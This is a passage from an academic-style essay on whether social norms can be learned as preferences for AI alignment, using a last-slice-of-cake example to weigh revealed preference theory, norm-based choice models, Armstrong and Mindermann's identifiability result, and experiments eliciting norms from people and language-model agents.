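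*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasises that sanctions teach onlookers what is normative. It argues that standard models of reinforcement learning have trouble explaining why uninvolved people punish and how people learn norms by watching others. This is a fair criticism of treating punishment as a number that trains whoever receives it. Jeon and colleagues instead treat punishment as evidence, and an onlooker could also apply their formula, so the criticism doesn't refute them.

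A better way to separate the two readings is to look for punishments that the punisher's own tastes would not predict. Suppose a guest tells the brother off for taking the last slice of cake, although he is her boss and may hold it against her. She has already said that she is too full for cake, so she isn't competing for the slice. She always finishes the last slice herself at home, so she evidently has no distaste for what he did. If mere dislike would produce such a rebuke 2 per cent of the time and a rule would produce it 60 per cent of the time, this one event favours the rule by 30 to 1.

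These features work best together. A guest who was still hungry might rebuke him out of envy, and one who was full might rebuke him simply because she disliked him, if she had nothing to lose by speaking up.

A reductionist can still say that she prefers people to follow the rule, strongly enough to risk annoying her boss. That is probably true, but because her preference is about a rule, a developer has to learn the rule before predicting when she will act on that preference. Unlike someone with a simple dislike, she should stop objecting if the friends agree that anyone may take the last slice.

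She could also be acting on a personal normative belief. Her rebuke can't rule this out, even if it leaves her worse off and she isn't acting out of self-interest. The learner would need to see whether other guests object too, whether they back her up or tell her to mind her own business, and whether she keeps objecting once she finds nobody agrees with her.

### Rules nobody breaks, and people nobody punishes

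Sanctions can reveal a norm only if somebody breaks it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call norms that nobody thinks to violate "passive norms", and they acknowledge that their classifiers may miss them. If no one has ever posted a spoiler in a forum, the moderators' removals can't show that spoilers are forbidden there. This gap is serious because people hardly ever break some of the most important norms. For example, nobody at dinner threatens the other guests with the cake knife, so a learner will never see anyone punished for it.

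The gap can appear even after a learner has learned the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training their classifiers after 50 million steps because, when training continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers received no more examples of it and lost the ability to predict the group's disapproval, so the behaviour returned.

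A learner can fill part of this gap by using compliance as evidence, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's does, but it then has to distinguish forbidden conduct from conduct that nobody was tempted by. A norm that is also a law, as in the cake knife example, is easier to learn from the criminal code.

Power also affects who punishes and who gets punished. One of the eight norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found almost everywhere on Reddit is against abusing and criticising moderators. The moderators enforce it, and many of the removed comments came from members who were unhappy with how they enforced it. The removals show that criticising moderators is risky, but not that most members think it is wrong. Similarly, a guest who never hears anyone criticise the host may conclude that hosts can do as they like, when her friends are waiting until they are outside to criticise the host.

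Hadfield's view can partly account for this, because a group can enforce a classification that is unfair. But a norm that a few people impose on the rest is different from a standard that members commonly believe applies. A developer could distinguish the two by comparing the moderators' removals with the members' votes on comments, or by asking the members, but either way the evidence would again be votes or ratings.

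### Regular behaviour without a norm

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that a behaviour can be a convention without being a norm. People may repeat it because there is a precedent for it, even though nobody encourages it or discourages the alternative. For example, a group of friends may always sit in the same chairs but not mind if somebody moves. A learner that sees few sanctions may therefore mistake a convention for a norm.

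Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, looked for this difference in simulated societies of language models. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token in the pot returned only 0.4 tokens to the agent that gave it, although the group gained overall. In most versions, the researchers also asked each agent after every round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

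The agents' contributions converged, but seemingly for different reasons. In the next round, agents running on Mistral 7B closed about 66 per cent of the gap to the contribution they had called acceptable, but 13 per cent of the gap to the one they had called typical. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini moved towards what they had called typical and hardly at all towards what they had called acceptable. An observer who saw only stable contributions might have concluded that both groups followed the same norm.

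This is suggestive evidence at best. The game is very simple and the four models are small and old. GPT-4o-mini gave no answer to the question about acceptable contributions a quarter of the time, which may explain its result. Muralidharan and colleagues also warn that an agent's answer to a prompt is not direct evidence of what the model represents internally. Asking the questions also changed the agents' behaviour, since those that had to answer them contributed between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens more on average. The study supports the point that conduct alone doesn't reveal a norm, but it dealt with this by asking for a number from 0 to 10, much as the format claim would predict.

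Language models have trouble telling habits from norms. Wynn and colleagues put a language model into an online debate whose members refused to share their reasoning unless the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. The members never said which rule the newcomer had broken. When they also had harmless habits, such as using a made-up word, the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised needless imitation.

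Li and colleagues tested stronger models in small simulated communities with 50 arbitrary norms, where a red cross marked anyone who broke one. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, Claude Opus 5 completed its tasks without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 per cent. The best human participant for each norm averaged 88 per cent on half of the norms. The models learned mostly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw them break this supposed rule 173 times without being punished, but dropped it only after being punished itself.

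Norms would probably be harder to infer from sanctions in real communities, since Li and colleagues used fixed norms and made every sanction public and immediate. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent. A developer with a current model would therefore do better to write the rule down, if anyone in the community can state it.

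## Whether calling every response a choice settles anything

With a little ingenuity, one can describe any evidence about norms as a choice, as the reward-rational formalism does. Someone who writes down a rule could have written a different one, and someone who frowns could have kept a straight face. But the same description fits many things that have nothing to do with preferences.

According to the format claim, an answer is preference data because the respondent picked it from a set of options. The objection is that this is trivial because it applies to answers about anything, including norms. A nurse who reads a thermometer and writes down 38.5 could have written 37, and a worker sorting photographs for an image classifier who clicks "cat" could have clicked "dog". By the same reasoning, the patient's temperature and the animal in the photograph would be preference data too.

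### Thermometers and photographs

Jeon and colleagues count a type of feedback as a reward-rational choice if one can model it, given some grounding, as a choice that approximately maximises reward. The nurse's thermometer reading meets this definition. Her options are the numbers on the scale, and each number can ground to a robot entering it in the patient's file. If the correct entry has a reward of 1 and every other entry has 0, she has made a reward-rational choice. Inferring the reward function from her reading is then just an indirect way of inferring the temperature.

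An ordinary image classifier also uses the same exponential formula to turn scores into probabilities, but it scores labels instead of replies. Training raises the probability of the labels that people picked. Whether a photograph shows a cat is still a question of fact, so using this formula does not make people's labels a matter of taste.

So the format claim isn't enough to establish the measurement objection. If it were, a parallel argument would show that temperature data add nothing to preference learning. But a developer could collect people's preferences about the weather without learning today's temperature.

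A reductionist may answer that "choice" describes only the form in which data reach the developer. That is reasonable, and useful to an engineer who wants one program to handle several kinds of data. But it leaves open what the data are about, so the claim about content needs a separate argument. Saying that the nurse prefers to write down the truth doesn't help, because every honest answer would then express a preference, and the developer would still have to separate answers about temperature from answers about cake and answers about what other people would mind.

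### What a choice reveals

Revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, would close this gap. Economists use it to infer what people prefer from what they choose. Someone who takes coffee when she could have had tea reveals a preference for coffee. If the theory is right, every choice reveals a preference, and the content claim seems to follow directly from the format claim.

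Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the theory "completely untenable". One of his reasons is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so an economist needs to know what each believes before inferring what he prefers.

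The same goes for the untouched slice of cake. One guest may leave it because he dislikes marzipan, while another would love it but leaves it because she thinks the others would mind. Part of the difference between them is a normative expectation.

Hausman partly disagrees with the defenders of norms. He takes preferences to be total evaluations, which rank alternatives by everything that matters to the person apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. That includes moral commitments, and it would include a wish not to offend. On this view, the guest who wants the cake does prefer to leave it, all things considered. A reductionist can therefore agree with Hausman that norms influence preferences, but can't use his account to recover those preferences from choices alone.

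He also objects that identifying preferences with choices makes explanations trivial. If someone asks why David chose a dish, the answer is always that he preferred it to the others. People also have preferences about things they never choose between. A voter cares who wins the election, although she chooses only how to vote.

### Preference as a description of choice

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the economists. She argues that a preference in a decision-theoretic model means only that a person does or would choose one option over another, so the model attributes no desire or judgment to that person. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, but an economist who wants to predict their choices can often leave these differences out of the model. The same model can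 then apply to rats and pigeons, which presumably make choices quite differently.

To deal with cases like Tony's, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts a "limited mentalism", which means that an economist has to consider people's beliefs when describing their options. Vincent chose Pizza Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony chose it when, as far as he knew, he couldn't, so they no longer count as having made the same choice. Hausman finds this awkward because an economist can't see from their behaviour what they were choosing between, and learning what people believe requires assumptions about what they want.

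Options also need detailed descriptions. Thoma imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the house. Her flatmate can't explain this as indifference, because on each day she would have stuck with her choice even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted. If his model describes the options only as "coffee" and "tea", her choices contradict each other. They make sense once the descriptions include whether she has an important meeting. He may also have to include how good the coffee is, whether they are short of milk and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

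But he would actually say only that she wanted to stay calm for her meeting and thought tea would make her less nervous. Thoma argues that decision theory doesn't itself supply such explanations, though it can help people find them by drawing attention to the features that affect choices.

This is a coherent defence of revealed preference theory, but it does little to support the reductionist. If a preference is just a description of a choice, saying that the guest's answer reveals a preference only repeats that she gave it. The content claim would be true, but it would no longer conflict with the economists' view that her answer reports a belief about the table. Thoma's account also leaves room for norms, since "she thought the others would mind" is the sort of short explanation one might draw from a guest's choices.

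Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the complaint about trivial explanations, arguing that one can explain a choice by showing how it fits into a pattern. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism. Guala thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states. Whichever of them is right, the measurement objection is not much stronger. Hausman, Thoma and Guala disagree about where beliefs belong in the account, but all of them include beliefs.

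### One slice or two

Sen criticised revealed preference theory for a different reason. Economists who use the theory usually require choices to be consistent. One common condition is that if a person picks an option from a long menu, she should still be willing to pick it from a shorter menu that contains it. Without a condition like this, her choices won't fit any fixed ranking.

Our guest breaks this condition. When two slices remain, her menu is slice 1, slice 2 or no slice, and she takes slice 1. When only slice 1 remains, she takes no slice. She therefore ranks slice 1 above no slice in the first case and below it in the second.

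Sen's example, in a 1993 article that *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses at length, used apples in a fruit basket. He saw nothing wrong with the person's choices, and he doubted that anyone could judge choices consistent or inconsistent without considering something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. In the guest's case, the missing fact is that she thinks it rude to take the last one.

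Another of Sen's examples shows the risk of inferring norms from inconsistent choices. A woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. Her choices follow the same pattern as the guest's, since she picks *x* (tea) over *y* (staying home) but picks *y* when *z* (cocaine) is added. Yet her reason may have nothing to do with manners. She may stay home because of what the offer of cocaine suggests about her host. A program that received only the menus and the choices could not tell whether she was being polite or was worried about him.

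### Norms as lists of forbidden choices

Bossert and Suzumura show how an economist can keep the idea of a fixed ranking and still allow for the guest's manners. They represent a norm as a list *N* of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids people to choose from that menu. Removing the forbidden options from a menu *S* leaves the admissible ones, *A(S)*. A person's choices fit the norm if there is a ranking *R* such that, for every menu, the options she is willing to choose are

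$$C(S) = \{x \in A(S) : x \text{ ranks at least as high as every } y \in A(S)\}$$

For the guest, the list needs one entry, which forbids taking slice 1 when the menu is slice 1 and nothing. Taking nothing is then the only admissible option, so she does that. When two slices remain, every option is admissible and she takes the one she ranks highest. A single ranking with cake above nothing therefore fits both choices. If the list is empty, the theory reduces to the ordinary one.

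The theory still rules out some behaviour. Suppose the guest takes a slice when two remain but takes nothing when three remain. If the norm forbids only taking the last slice, no ranking fits her choices, because the norm allowed both options each time and she chose cake in one case and nothing in the other.

However, the economist has to bring in the list from outside, and Bossert and Suzumura require only that it leave at least one admissible option on every menu. One could therefore forbid everything the guest didn't choose, and any behaviour would fit. They don't recommend such arbitrary lists. They offer a way to add any norm to the theory, but they don't claim to show which norm people have.

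Even two sensible lists can fit the same choices equally well. Suppose the guest dislikes cake, and the rule at this table is that it is rude to refuse food when there is plenty. She takes nothing when one slice remains because she prefers to, and takes a slice when two remain because the rule requires it. The list now forbids taking nothing when two slices remain, and the ranking places taking nothing above taking cake. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, identifies the patterns of choice that fit only one norm. The guest's pattern isn't one of them, and the easiest way to find out which rule she follows is to ask her.

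### The last slice as a separate option

A reductionist doesn't need a list of forbidden choices if they treat taking the last slice as a separate option. Suppose the guest most prefers to take a slice that isn't the last, then to take nothing, and then to take the last slice. That fixed ranking fits everything she did.

This describes her behaviour well. It treats the rule as part of what she wants, and Sen himself allowed preferences to depend on the process of choosing. But it is hard to say where redescription should stop. If we may redescribe an option whenever a choice looks inconsistent, we can attach the whole menu to it, so that slice 1 from a plate of two and slice 1 from a plate of three count as different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so the consistency condition can never fail. We can build a ranking by giving 1 to whatever the person chose from each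 menu and 0 to everything else.

That ranking would fit a guest who took the last slice only on Tuesdays, or only from blue plates. It would also be useless for predicting what she does next, as adding a third slice shows.

| How the model describes the options | Does a ranking fit her choices with one and two slices? | Prediction with three slices |
|---|---|---|
| "A slice" or "nothing" | No | None |
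| The same, plus whether the slice is the last one | Yes | She takes a slice |
| The same, plus everything else on the menu | Yes | None |

The middle description is clearly the best, but picking it requires knowing something about manners. If one slice of chocolate cake and one slice of lemon cake remain, each is the last of its kind, but neither is the last slice of cake. Whether the guest may take the chocolate slice depends on the rule's purpose. Bossert and Suzumura raise a similar problem for an earlier theory, in which a polite person takes the second-best item. If one apple and one orange are left, someone who prefers apples needn't take the orange, because everyone else may prefer oranges.

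The description "the only one left" also fits options that people refuse for reasons other than politeness. In another of Sen's examples, a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have chosen the government's paper from a full newsstand now refuses to buy it in protest. She would still refuse it if others assured her that nobody else wanted it, whereas the guest would probably take the cake if given the same assurance.

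In practice, the reductionist has a stronger case than these examples suggest. A modern reward model takes the user's whole message as input, including how many slices are left and who is at the table. Nobody has to decide in advance that being the last slice matters, since training can pick out the features that best predict the annotators' answers. A reward model can therefore represent the rule about the last slice without a separate list of norms. But it could equally represent an arbitrary rule, such as one about Tuesdays, and its fit to past answers doesn't show that it will handle a new situation correctly.

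### Can every moral theory maximise something?

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most good, and other theories seem to contradict them. Suppose a guest thinks she must not lie to the host about the cake, even if her lie would stop two other guests from telling lies that are just as bad. But if lies are bad and she should bring about as little bad as possible, she ought to lie.

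Yet we can recast her view as maximising something if we give each person their own ranking, in which one lie by that person is worse than two lies by others. If she also refuses to lie today even to prevent herself from lying twice tomorrow, her ranking has to make a lie now worse than two lies later. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. With enough such adjustments, a ranking can match the verdicts of a great many theories about which acts are right.

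Defenders of the method value it as a common format for comparing theories, which is also the appeal of the reward-rational formalism. Critics reply that a philosopher who infers the ranking from the verdicts can't then use it to explain them. The guest ranks her own lies low because she thinks she mustn't lie, so the ranking can't explain why she thinks that.

Consequentialism has more content if the good must be the same no matter who is acting, but the guest's view doesn't meet that requirement, so it remains an alternative. The reductionist about norms is in the same position. Their claim can be false only if they limit redescription, and without limits it is uninformative.

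### Behaviour without assumptions

Suppose a developer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even this would not determine what she wants. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The developer sees only the behaviour π, where

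$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. For example, a guest who always leaves the last slice may want it very much but be hopeless at getting what she wants.

One would like to dismiss such explanations as far-fetched and choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, using the length of the shortest computer program as their measure of simplicity. These three explanations fit any behaviour and are all very simple:

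| How the agent plans | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the highest immediate reward | A reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and 0 for anything else |
| Picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward | A reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does, and 0 for anything else |
| Always behaves as she does, whatever the reward | Nothing |

The first of these is a form of the reductionist's unlimited redescription, because it too infers the ranking from the behaviour. A program for any of the three needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the explanation has to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann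 therefore conjecture that realistic explanations are longer than the three in the table. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as simple as the original, provided that the programming language is reasonable.

This reversal is possible because the probability of a pick depends on β multiplied by the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they consider better. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", meaning that they concern what people plausibly want and how rational they are, not social norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the result as a reason to doubt that an AI system could learn people's biases alongside their preferences without such assumptions.

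For example, the guest truthfully reports a rule she thinks is silly. Her answer fits her own ranking if β is negative and the table's ranking if β is positive, so the developer has to look at the question she was asked to decide which reading is right.

### Does the same problem affect norms?

Inferring norms from conduct alone is at least as hard as inferring preferences. The learner has to separate what people want, how well they pursue it and which rules they follow, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann had only the first two unknowns. The guest's conduct, for example, could come from liking cake and obeying one rule or from disliking it and obeying another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program learned rules in its simulated orchard only because they built in the assumption that the other agents pursued their own desires and mostly complied.

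Asking people helps, but interpreting their answers still requires assumptions. A researcher can check the guest's guess about the others' answers, as in Bicchieri and Xiao's method, without a theory of the guest's wants or biases. But inferring what the friends believe from what they said requires assuming that they understood the question and answered sincerely, since a group of people who always said the opposite of what they thought could also pass the check.

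This assumption is mild, and people rely on it whenever they ask a stranger for directions. A developer can also make it about preferences, by asking the guest whether she would like the cake. But the seven other people can confirm or contradict only what she says about the table, not what she says about her own appetite. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore less of a problem for learning norms than for learning preferences when researchers ask several people about each other, but it is just as much of a problem when they only watch.

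Armstrong and Mindermann's result may even give preference learners a reason to ask about shared standards. They observe that people often agree when they judge each other's behaviour as irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. A developer who wants to infer preferences could try to collect those judgments, which would include beliefs about what a sensible person wants and how she goes about getting it. The judgments differ between cultures, and people given the same problem can disagree about which answer is rational, so the developer would face many of the difficulties of measuring norms.

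### The version that survives

The objection becomes serious if the reductionist limits how options can be redescribed. The reductionist would then be claiming that a preference model with a restricted set of option descriptions predicts people's responses as well as a model that also represents norms. This claim can be false, and a developer can test it.

For a fair test, both sides must fix in advance which features of a situation their models may use. The preference model ranks options described by those features, and the norm model adds a limited set of rules about what is forbidden to such a ranking. The developer fits both models to the same responses and compares their predictions in situations not used for fitting. If the preference model predicts equally well, the developer has no predictive reason to represent norms separately.

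Suppose both models can use the kind of cake, the number of slices left and whether anyone has offered them round. After enough dinners with the eight friends, the preference model will probably do as well as the other model. It learns that taking the last slice ranks low unless the guest offers it round first, without having to represent this as a rule. For a stable group in familiar situations, the reductionist may well be right.

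Now the guest visits a household that takes leftovers as an insult. The norm model can replace one rule with another and keep what it has learned about how much she likes cake. The preference model has only her old ranking, so it wrongly predicts that she will leave the slice. It could learn a new ranking from new choices, but would have to do so for every household.

The reductionist might ask to add a feature for whether the group would mind, and the preference model would then probably predict the guest's behaviour very well. But somebody has to find out whether each group would mind, and the obvious way is to ask its members what they think of people who take the last slice. The model would then be using data about norms, and the developer could no longer say that such data add nothing.

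So which features the reductionist may use matters more than whether the responses are choices. A reductionist who distinguishes giving from taking only after seeing how Krupka and Weber's students behaved hasn't predicted anything, and neither has a defender of norms who adds a new rule every time a guest does something unexpected.

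## Whether answers about norms differ from answers about preferences

Asking a household whether it would mind somebody taking the last slice is useful only if the answers differ from what the members would say about their own wishes. According to the content claim, the answers don't differ in kind, because both report preferences. Researchers can test this by asking the same person to rate the same act on the same scale, changing only whether the question is about the norm or the person's own preference.

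Suppose our guest rates, from 1 to 6, how much she would like to take the last slice, how right she thinks taking it is, and how right most people at the table would think it is. If she answers 6, 5 and 2, neither the act nor the scale can explain the gaps, because both were the same for all three questions. Carelessness might explain some of the gaps, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. A careful researcher would therefore ask one question twice and check that her answers to different questions differ by more than her two answers to the same one.

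The researcher should also compare each person's own opinion with what that person expects others to think, because averages can hide differences between the two. Suppose four of the friends think taking the slice is fine but expect the others to object, while the other four think it is rude but expect the others to allow it. The average opinion and the average expectation could be identical, even though each friend gave two different answers.

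### One person, two questions

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, came closest to this test. They had 250 people in Cologne rate the actions in four games on a six-point scale of appropriateness, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. The games were the dictator game, a version of it in which a tax takes 40 per cent of any gift, one about refusing a stingy offer, and one about paying to punish a stingy dictator. The order of the questions was random, and nobody knew about the second set while answering the first.

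The two sets of ratings were closely related, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.76 depending on the game, but a person's two ratings of an action differed in 48 to 56 per cent of cases. These differences were spread across the participants, with about 90 per cent of them giving different ratings for between a quarter and three-quarters of the actions. Bašić and Verrina also found substantial differences in seven further games and in vignettes about topics such as nepotism and tax evasion.

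Some of these differences may be noise. A move from 4 to 5 counts as a difference, and the comparison didn't repeat any question, so it doesn't show how often people would make such a move when answering the same question twice. The instructions also told people to answer each question independently of the other opinion, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

What the same people did about four weeks later is more convincing. They came to a laboratory and played the games for money, and Bašić and Verrina estimated how far each rating influenced their choices. They extended Krupka and Weber's formula by one term, so that person *i*'s utility from an action *a* is

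$$U_i(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma S_i(a) + \delta P_i(a)$$

Here *V(π(a))* is the value of the money, *S* is how appropriate the person thinks society finds the action, and *P* is how appropriate she finds it herself. About half the participants chose in private. The rest knew they would have to stand up afterwards, give their first names and read out what they had done.

| One point higher on the six-point scale | Odds of choosing the action, in private | Odds of choosing the action, before an audience |
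|---|---|---|
| Society's opinion | 1.16 times as high | 1.56 times as high |
| Own opinion | 1.43 times as high | 1.48 times as high |

These figures come from their estimates for all four games combined. The audience clearly raised the influence of society's opinion, while the small change for people's own opinions could be due to chance. If both ratings had measured the same thing with some noise, the audience should have changed their influence in much the same way. However, the audience's effect was clear in only two of the four games.

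Each extra euro raised the odds of choosing an action in private by more than half, even after allowing for both ratings. If people had simply given high personal ratings to whatever they wanted to do, those ratings would already have reflected the effect of the money, and adding it should not have improved the prediction. These people's views about what was right were therefore one influence on their preferences but did not fully determine them.

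The study also provides some support for developers who would rather not ask people about others' views. Bicchieri reported that personal normative beliefs often don't correlate with behaviour, but in this study they predicted private choices better than beliefs about society did. Using both ratings usually worked best, although the gain justified the extra term in only half of the comparisons under the stricter of two statistical criteria.

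### What people approve and what they choose

Krupka and Weber's results show a wide gap between approval and choice, although they did not ask their raters for personal opinions. In the standard dictator game, 83 per cent of raters called an even split very appropriate, and 82 per cent called keeping all $10 very inappropriate. When 52 other students played with real money, 8 split the $10 evenly and 16 kept all of it. If the ratings had measured what people wanted to do, almost a third of the players would have chosen the option that people like them wanted least.

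The ratings were still good for predicting how behaviour would change. Raters disapproved of taking even $1 when both people started with $5, so in that version they rated slight greed much closer to extreme greed. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more players would either split the money evenly or take all of it. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, the share of players who split evenly rose from 17 to 37 per cent. Among those who left the other person with less than half, the share who left nothing rose from 40 to 52 per cent.

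They also looked at an earlier experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, in which dictators could decline to play. A dictator who declined kept $10, and the other person never learned that there had been anything to share. With this option, average giving fell by about half. Raters gave declining an average score of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping the same $10 in the standard game. Our guest might similarly think it less rude to eat the last slice in the kitchen before anyone has seen it, though the others go without cake either way.

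However, the ratings might reflect preferences about other people's conduct. Someone can want dictators to share and still want to keep the money when her own turn comes, so a gap between ratings and choices doesn't rule this out. Mistakes about what others disapprove of are harder to explain as preferences, because people may believe that others disapprove of something while wishing they didn't.

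### Men who misjudged their neighbours

Pluralistic ignorance can lead people to act against their own view because they fear what others would think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for it among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew about half of the others on average.

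In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the high level of agreement. In a separate national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues let half of the respondents report only how many statements on a list they supported, not which ones. This method put support at 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent from direct questions.

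Strictly, pluralistic ignorance means believing that most others hold the opposite view. Many of these men merely underestimated support, since an average guess of 63 per cent is still a majority in favour. Their own opinions also influenced their guesses. Supporters guessed that about 19 of the other 29 men were in favour, and opponents guessed about 13. A report about other people therefore partly reflects the respondent's own view, but the two can still differ widely.

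Bursztyn and colleagues showed half of the men the true level of support in their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men and asked what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told the true level of support |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
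| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could be due to chance, and the husbands reported every outcome except the sign-ups. The rise in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low, among whom the rate went from 21 to 34 per cent. Men who had guessed too high signed up slightly less often after seeing the truth, though the study was too small to show that the two groups reacted differently.

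The men learned only what other men thought, not anything about wages or working conditions, and some of them chose differently. A developer who had collected only the men's own opinions would have found 87 per cent support and could not have predicted this change. The information may also have changed some men's own opinions, and nobody asked for those again. But Bursztyn and colleagues found the same effect among men who had supported women's work from the start, so persuasion is unlikely to be the main explanation.

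### Respondents with something to gain

If answers about norms only reflected preferences, people with opposite interests should give different answers. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) compared three groups of 38 students in Maastricht. Two groups had just played the dictator game, one as dictators and the other as recipients, and the third had not played. They then used the coordination-game method with all three groups.

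Dictators gave keeping everything an average rating of −0.86, recipients −0.84 and onlookers −0.81. The ratings for an even split were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82. No difference between the groups was statistically significant for any action. Dictators earned the bonus by matching another dictator's rating, so they could have earned just as much by agreeing that greed was acceptable.

Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people for their own judgments of fairness before and after playing similar games. People who had acted unfairly by their original standard later changed the standard to suit what they had done. The contrast suggests that self-interest biases reports of a shared norm less than it biases personal opinions. However, the two studies had different designs, and groups of 38 could easily be too small to reveal a slight bias like the one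 Fallucchi and colleagues found in unpaid answers about bonuses.

### What others do and what they approve of

People's answers about a norm can also differ depending on whether they are asked what others do or what others approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao gave dictators in a dictator game information designed to change what they expected other dictators to do, or what they expected them to think right. When the two expectations conflicted, the one about conduct predicted how much dictators gave, and the one about approval had no significant effect of its own. Similarly, a guest who knows that everyone disapproves of taking the last slice, but has seen everyone do it, may well take it. A developer who asked her only what the others approve of would predict that she would leave it.

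*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two expectations were close. In each of ten rounds, three people and a computer program each received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Some groups were told that the fourth member was an AI and others that it was human. Afterwards, the 236 participants included in the analysis said what they thought others had contributed and what they thought others believed one should contribute. The median answers were 40.8 and 45.6 tokens, and the median actual contribution was 41.0. The label made no detectable difference to contributions or to either expectation.

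Everyone had seen the group's total after each round, so it isn't surprising that they knew roughly what others gave. Mutzner and colleagues also collected ratings of appropriateness, which differed from the expected contribution. People rated giving 75 or 100 tokens as more appropriate (3.45 on average) than giving 50 (3.21), although they thought that others expected only about 46. A rating of appropriateness may reflect what people admire, while a question about what one should give may reflect the least that others will accept. For example, it would be admirable for our guest to give her own slice to the cook, but nobody expects her to.

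Mutzner and colleagues' study can separate the two expectations, but they report no measure of the participants' own normative beliefs, so it can't show whether 45.6 tokens differs from what participants themselves thought right.

### When the answers agree

The best evidence for the reductionist comes from König-Kersting's *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (2025), in which 1,228 Americans, recruited online, rated the 11 possible gifts in the standard dictator game. In four versions of the task, they earned a bonus for matching the most common rating. In the other two, they earned no bonus and gave either their own view of what was socially appropriate or what they thought most others would say. The average ratings in the two unpaid versions were practically identical to each other and to those in the original coordination game, so a developer who had only asked for opinions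 would have found the same norm.

The study compared the averages of different people, so it can't rule out a group like the four and four friends. Bašić and Verrina found that individuals' two ratings differed about half the time in the dictator game as well. The average ratings in König-Kersting's study also varied unusually little, from −0.10 to 0.56, whereas other studies typically find a range of about −0.80 to 0.90. A narrow range leaves less room for a difference to appear. König-Kersting suspects that the range was narrow because people saw the gifts one at a time in random order.

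Many participants also had trouble with the task. In the first of two experiments, only 52 per cent could say afterwards whether they had been asked for their own view or other people's. Questions before the task raised this to 69 per cent in the second experiment, and the ratings hardly changed. Confusion may do no harm, or people's own views and the norm may be too close in this game for confusion to matter. König-Kersting leans towards the second explanation and warns against expecting the same agreement where opinions and norms diverge.

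Like Huffman and colleagues' results, König-Kersting's suggest that asking about other people changes the average answer little where a norm is settled. But a developer has to know that the norm is settled before dropping the question about other people. They can find out by asking a small sample both questions and checking whether the answers match.

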